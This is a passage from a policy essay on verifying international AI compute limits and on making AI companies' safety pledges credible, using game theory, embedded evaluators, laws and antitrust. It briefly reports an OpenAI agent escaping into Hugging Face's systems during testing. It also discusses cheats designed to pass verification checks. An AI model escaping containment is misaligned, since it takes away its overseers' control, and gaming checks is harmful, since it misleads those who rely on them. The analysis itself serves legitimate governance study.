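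Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. Suppose a country owns a million H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. The missing 1,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. That would break the agreement but gain the country little, since models trained with more operations already exist. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years. To finish it in 90 days, the country would need to hide about 12,900 chips.

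Once inspectors have located the chips, they also need to know how the chips are being used. Training a large model requires chips to exchange a lot of data, so a device on the cables between them could compare that traffic with what the operator has declared. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. If a data centre reports work that should use 80 megawatt-hours and the meter shows 95, inspectors could ask the operator to explain the other 15.

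Inspectors could use recordings to check the declared work itself. The chips or attached devices would log what they ran, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run on separate computers to see whether they got the same result. To protect the developer's secrets, both countries could examine those computers beforehand and limit their output to whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might design code and data to pass such a partial repeat, and researchers don't yet have reliable tests for this.

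Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a breach. If each of 100 people in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is about 10%. AI systems that do much of the research could therefore make a secret project less likely to be reported by reducing the number of people in it.

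Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, including monitoring by their own intelligence agencies, so that one could catch what another missed. They expect that, for now, a determined state could get around checks that rely on chips and attached devices. The interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence available today might be enough to expose a large project, but they give much less assurance about a small one.

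Even perfect checks would not stop a government from breaking the agreement openly. The country with a million chips could, in principle, do the larger run in 28 hours of computing, although preparing it would take much longer. Under MIRI's draft, the response would be diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips intact might allow a country to move before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the ordinary uses of AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

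### Why the checks get weaker

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies annual reductions by factors of three and six to the secret 90-day run above, ignoring improvements in the chips.

| Years after signing | H100s to hide if efficiency triples yearly | H100s to hide if it rises sixfold yearly |
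|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 360 |
| 3 | 480 | 60 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 |

The project would fit under the draft's 16-chip limit in less than four years at the faster rate, or about six years at the slower one. A cheater would then no longer need an illegal data centre. Lowering the thresholds would help for a while, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

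That is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement to 50%, the project would take more than 16 years to fit under the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to keep track of. But research leaves less evidence than a data centre does. A government that suspects its rival of continuing in secret can easily do the same to prepare for the agreement's collapse.

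A steady decline in the ability to check compliance is dangerous for the same reason as a known last round in a repeated game. If both governments were sure that checks would stop working in six years, and that neither would keep the limit after that, they would have little to gain from restraint in year five. The same reasoning could then apply to each earlier year, back to the signing. In practice the date is uncertain, and the governments could tighten the agreement before it arrived.

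Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden breakthroughs, because these would come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. But a breakthrough could be less harmful to an agreement's stability than a steady decline, because governments can't work backwards from an unknown date to decide when to leave. The two dangers call for different responses, since the warning that comes with a steady decline gives governments time to repair an agreement as well as time to plan their exit.

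The draft may already be out of date in one respect. It focuses on training, on the assumption that nobody has yet trained a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run or that can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that if somebody has, governments would also have to control the use of existing models, which requires more invasive checks. The restrictions that developers placed on their strongest models in 2026 suggest that such a model will exist soon, if one doesn't already.

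### Could the United States and China keep a limit?

The case that rival governments could cooperate on AI starts from a shared fear that a model its developer can't control may damage both countries, whoever built it. When an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who took even a 10% risk of extinction seriously would agree to stop. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly.

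Those precedents suggest that a serious scare could change what governments want, but they don't suggest that fear alone will do so before one happens. There is better evidence that the United States and China can keep up modest arrangements. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite the two countries' long-running military talks on safety at sea, and conclude that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. A halt to AI development would be much broader and would require both countries to give up more.

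The argument against a limit is that a technological lead is too valuable to give up. MIRI admits that its draft would end America's lead. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. So the fear that might support a limit can also be a reason to race. At Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position does not prove that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

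If both governments preferred a joint limit to racing alone, imperfect checks could be enough. In the earlier stag hunt, a player had to be two-thirds sure that the others would hold back. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to try cheating would be that sure if inspectors could catch and stop one attempt in three. If it thinks cheating is 90% likely, inspectors would have to stop 63% of attempts. But if the United States values racing alone more than a joint limit, it could refuse even if it were certain that China would comply.

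Doubt already seems to affect domestic laws. Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to back away from stricter AI rules for fear of their country falling behind the other. But American technology lobbyists encouraged that fear, and some of the lawmakers may have opposed the rules anyway.

Export controls make these promises harder to check. They help the United States keep its lead, and it tightened them again in November 2026, a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which Bessent thinks is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to count most of the world's advanced chips by watching a few companies outside China. Checks on how buyers use exported chips might eventually replace some of the bans, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but the checks would have to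 become reliable first.

Both governments currently act more as if they value a lead than as if they share a fear. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which required little of them, but they kept the chips that a serious limit would have to cover out of the hotline proposal. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, expects restrictions on releasing models to become possible only after gradual steps have rebuilt some trust. MIRI also describes reaching its agreement in stages. Going slowly creates a problem for AI that it did not create for missile treaties, because each year spent building trust leaves more chips to find and lets a cheat do more with the ones that inspectors miss.

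## What makes a pledge credible when later defection is foreseen

A pledge can be credible even when people expect that someone will later want to break it, as long as that party would then gain too little or lose too much by doing so. Companies and governments can arrange this in several ways, each of which changes a different part of a defector's calculation.

| Device | What it mainly changes |
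|---|---|
| A bond or hostage | What a defector loses if caught |
| Evaluators inside companies | The chance of detection and how soon it comes |
| A pledge that waits for enough signatures | How much a company must trust others before it signs |
| Small steps with short deadlines | The gain from each breach and the chance of another round |
| Notice before leaving | The gain from leaving by surprise |
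| Penalties and laws | What a defector loses if caught |

### Something to lose

Rulers who made peace used to hand over relatives as hostages, so that breaking the agreement would put those relatives in danger. Schelling saw this as one example of a general way to make promises believable. He pointed out that companies similarly benefit from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue.

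In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts. If a supplier builds a plant useful only for one customer's orders, the customer can reassure the supplier by putting up a "hostage", something the customer will lose if it cancels. Williamson thought the hostage should be worth much more to the giver than to the holder, because otherwise the holder might provoke a breach to keep it.

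A large enough bond can stop cooperation from unravelling even when everyone knows which round is last. In the earlier ten-round game, a company that releases a dangerous model in the last round gains 2 points if its rival holds back and 3 points if its rival releases too. If each company has deposited a bond worth more than 3 points and will lose it the first time it breaks the promise, holding back is the better choice in the last round, whatever the rival does. Neither company then expects a last-round breach that would give it a reason to break the promise earlier.

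The rules must let a company retaliate without losing its own bond. Otherwise, a company could break the promise in the first round, forfeit its bond, and then release every year against a rival that would lose its own bond by retaliating.

The bond must also grow with the temptation to defect and with the difficulty of proving a breach. If an auditor can prove only half of all breaches, the bond must exceed 6 points. If releasing alone also brings a decisive lead, which raises T from 5 to 9, the bond must exceed 12. A company might not own enough to post a bond that large.

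The best evidence from industry is indirect. Price-fixing cartels were less likely to break up if members had to compensate one another for overselling, and American nuclear utilities pay higher insurance premiums if inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations grade them poorly. None of the main AI pledges requires a deposit that a company would lose by breaking its commitments. The pledges are also vaguely worded, and the two researchers who scored each company on the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A company would be reluctant to stake billions of dollars on such uncertain judgements.

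### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the time a breach stays hidden. Suppose a company with a δ of 0.76 cheats and earns T every year until its rival finds out and retaliates for good. With T at 5, the company gains from cheating only if it can hide the breach for at least three years. With T at 9, two years is enough. Evaluators who publish a report every few months would be quick enough in both cases, if they noticed the breach and rivals believed them.

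Anthropic has gone furthest with this. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work at the company between August and October took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews.

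METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version of that report, in which the company thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

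METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is good evidence that evaluators can quickly correct what outsiders believe about a company.

Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can redact information that isn't public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

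That is a reasonable aim, but a pledge has to reassure those other developers. They have to take METR's word for most of what it found, much as a government might have to trust an inspector who can't describe a weapon's design. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what they are taking on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ between evaluators:

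- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI approves both its staff and its requests for access. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

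The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most here, because rivals know least about those models. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Although the committee can act on the report, it can't reassure rivals such as Google.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

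In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as TheZvi, thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's own promise. If so, within about two months OpenAI narrowed a promise about verifying commitments. Doubt about rivals' compliance is an unlikely reason, because Anthropic had already given METR access.

### Who pays the evaluators

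METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It can afford to work unpaid because donors committed about $71 million in the six months before its August funding update. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledges this conflict of interest and says that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet.

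Evaluators can lack independence even if nobody pays them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

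The last objection is the most serious for a pledge that people expect to fail. A company that planned to defect could first end the evaluators' access. Rivals would lose their source of evidence, though they would probably learn of this and could treat it as a warning.

A law could make evaluators' access harder to withdraw. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Amodei included embedded evaluators in his proposals for legislation, and that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Fees from the whole brokerage industry fund that authority, and it can fine or expel a firm. A similar body for AI could solve the problem of how evaluators are paid and give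 them some power.

Even well-funded evaluators need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Evaluators can count the chips in a training run more easily than they can judge whether the resulting model is safe. They would therefore help a pledge more if its terms were simple and observable.

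A company might also ignore what outside evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix the problems they find. INPO had the same difficulty at Peach Bottom, where its warnings achieved little until the regulator shut the plant.

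### Pledges that wait for rivals to sign

A company may refuse to sign a pledge to avoid being the only one holding back. The pledge can remove this risk by taking effect only after enough rivals have signed. In the earlier game with six companies, each gets 4 points if all hold back and 2 if all race. Suppose the pledge binds nobody until all six have signed. A company that signs gets 2 points if the others refuse, the same as if it hadn't signed, and may get 4 if they accept, so it has no reason to wait for them.

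This makes it safer to sign, but once the pledge takes effect, each company still has to be two-thirds sure that the other five will all keep it before it is safe to comply. A company that plans to cheat would also sign because, as Aumann pointed out, it still wants the others to hold back.

It is also difficult to choose how many companies must sign before the pledge takes effect. If each of the six companies has an 80% chance of signing and they decide independently, there is a 26% chance that all six sign and a 66% chance that at least five do. Requiring only five makes the pledge much more likely to start, but can leave one company free to race. Requiring all six gives each company a veto. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and three decades later it still isn't in force.

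A signature threshold protects a company from being the first to hold back. A competitor clause like OpenAI's instead applies safeguards from the start and lets the company loosen them only if a rival lapses, which protects it from being the last to hold back. Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay are closer to a signature threshold, but instead of signatures, which anybody can count, they depend on evidence about rivals' safeguards that may never become available.

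The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause similar work.
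4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause when a model fails safety tests. The first relies on public pressure alone, and the second on an agreement among the developers. In the third, all the developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty.

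The joint pause mainly makes holding back less damaging for a leading company, because its rivals don't overtake it when it reports a dangerous result. It should also reduce the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to conclude that a model was below a threshold. A shared auditor would improve detection too, since it would see every company's results and could notify all of them at once.

However, the scheme gives the other companies a reason to dispute the result, because one company's failed test would stop their work as well. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which other models count as similar. A company that wanted to keep training could argue that its model had a different design. The scheme also requires developers to restrict access to similar models they have already released, which they can't do with open models. Companies such as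 Mistral would therefore have to change their business to take part.

### Small steps and notice before leaving

Schelling recommended dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to make a large donation provided the other does too, whoever pays second can cheat. If they pay in instalments, neither risks more than one payment, and each payment is a chance to test the other's good faith.

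Dividing a pledge into small steps reduces the gain from any single breach and raises the chance of another round. If the contest has a 20% chance of ending within a year, its chance of ending within a month is less than 2%, so a company that breaks a monthly promise can expect to face its rivals again.

Cooperation could still unravel from a known last step, but much less would be at stake in that step. Suppose the companies divide one round of the ten-round game into ten equal steps. A bond worth just over 0.3 points would ensure that the last step is taken, whereas the undivided promise required a bond worth more than 3. With the last step assured, the earlier ones are easier to keep.

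An experiment published in 2020 by Maoliang Ye and colleagues supports starting small. Groups played a game in which everyone had to contribute for anyone to benefit, and they coordinated best at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually. The White House accord has a similar structure so far, with an auditor due by 31 December and control standards due a month later.

Some AI decisions can't be divided this way. A company can publish its tests one at a time, but releasing a model that would give it a decisive lead is one large step. Rivals who see the company hire an auditor would also learn little about whether it would release such a model.

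A notice period makes it less profitable to leave openly. If a company must announce a year in advance that it will stop holding back, its rival has time to prepare its own model, so the company gets 1 point instead of 5 in the first year after the promise ends. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, two years' notice gave Britain and the United States time to plan their new battleships. But notice does not prevent secret breaches, and the landmine treaty's six-month rule gave countries that feared an invasion a reason to leave early.

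AI companies mostly don't have to give notice before they weaken their safety frameworks. California requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, and the reasons for the change, within 30 days of making it. Rivals may therefore learn about weaker safeguards up to a month after they take effect. A pledge that required 90 days' warning would give rivals time to object, prepare or offer new terms.

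### Penalties for companies that sign and cheat

A voluntary pledge can still carry penalties if companies are free to refuse it but not to break it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of a race between two developers. The race takes about 100 steps, and the prize is 10,000 points. A careful developer loses 1 point per step and moves at a speed of 1, while a careless one loses no points and moves at 1.5. A careless developer that wins risks a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

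The kind of race depends on the level of risk. With these numbers, if the risk is below 33%, two developers earn more when both are careless than when both are careful. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if both were careful, but carelessness spreads. Above 78%, caution is profitable enough to spread without any agreement.

If the risk of disaster is 50% and we ignore the small earnings along the way, two careless developers can each expect only 75% of what each would get if both were careful. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize if there is no disaster, so it can expect 50% more than if both were careful.

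Han and colleagues then let the developers agree, before the race, to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and nobody penalises a developer that refuses. If one signs and then cuts corners, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. Han and colleagues followed a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most.

In much of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to sign, keep the promise to other signatories and punish those who broke it. These players were careless when the other developer refused to sign, so refusing brought no advantage. At low risk, most players openly declined to sign and took risks. Han and colleagues consider this a good result, because a rule that penalised every careless developer could suppress risk-taking that made the developers better off.

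The penalty has to be severe, and imposing it must not slow the punisher too much. In the main version, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the careful developer from 1 to 0.7, that developer still moves faster than the cheat. If punishing brings the developer to a standstill, some cheats survive in the population. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty, but a penalty half as large worked less well in the middle range.

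These results support penalties more than they support the kind of voluntary pledges AI companies have made. The model assumes that developers can see each other's breaches and that a disaster harms only the careless winner. A low risk to developers could still be a serious risk to the public. The 2026 accord also lets companies refuse to sign, but it doesn't penalize those that sign and cheat. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, groups did best when they talked and also voted to fine one another, which fits the model's main result.

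A modest penalty can also help sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company gets 5 points in a round if it alone defects (T), 3 if both sides cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P). Rivals notice every breach and retaliate, but an auditor can prove a breach only half the time. If the company loses 1 point for a proven breach, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, which reduces the immediate gain from defecting from 2 points to 1.5.

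The effect on the δ threshold depends on how long the penalty lasts:

| Expected penalty | Calculation | δ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 points for the first breach only | (4.5 − 3)/(4.5 − 1) | 0.43 |
| 0.5 points in every year of racing | (4.5 − 3)/(4.5 − 0.5) | 0.375 |

The continuing penalty works better because it also reduces profits in the years after the pledge collapses. Neither penalty would have much effect against a decisive lead. With T at 9, the one-off penalty lowers the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.73.

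### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California, New York and the European Union have all turned part of what companies used to promise voluntarily into law.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
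| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must still have the safeguards the Act requires and show in another way that it complies.

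These laws mainly increase the penalty for being caught, and the fines vary widely. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to stop such a company from releasing a model worth billions, although a public finding that it broke the law might also lead to lawsuits and lost customers. California's law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which should make violations easier to detect. A legal duty remains in force after the chief executive who made the promise leaves, so rivals have less need to guess what a successor will do.

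A law that enforces a company's own policy enforces only what the company puts in that policy. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause pledge in February.

Companies may doubt that the laws themselves will last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that expects a court to strike down a state law, or Congress to override it, has less reason to spend years preparing to comply. The EU's rules don't face this threat, but they could change too.

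### When antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. A promise to delay new products can look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because cheap bids led to dangerous buildings.

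The legal risk lowers R, the payoff for cooperating. If the threat of lawsuits reduces each company's payoff by half a point in every year that both hold back, R falls from 3 to 2.5, and the δ threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. That increase just cancels the benefit of the continuing penalty in the earlier calculation and more than cancels that of the one-off penalty. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, and antitrust allegations pressured American banks to leave their climate alliance.

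In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Both positions have some force. Companies can't be expected to sign an agreement that might expose them to criminal charges and damages, however useful it is. But the tools that would stabilise a safety pledge also stabilised the lysine cartel, whose members shared sales figures and compensated one another. A broad exemption could let the leading companies use safety meetings to fix prices or keep out smaller competitors.

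Narrower solutions seem more promising. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could notify companies about dangerous models, which might avoid some antitrust problems because the companies wouldn't have to exchange plans directly. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. If Congress required a pause by law, companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

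An antitrust exemption could cover only specified tests and pauses, not prices, customers or wages. The White House accord largely avoids antitrust problems because each company promises only to control and audit its own models. Antitrust law may therefore be another reason the accord contains nothing about slowing down.
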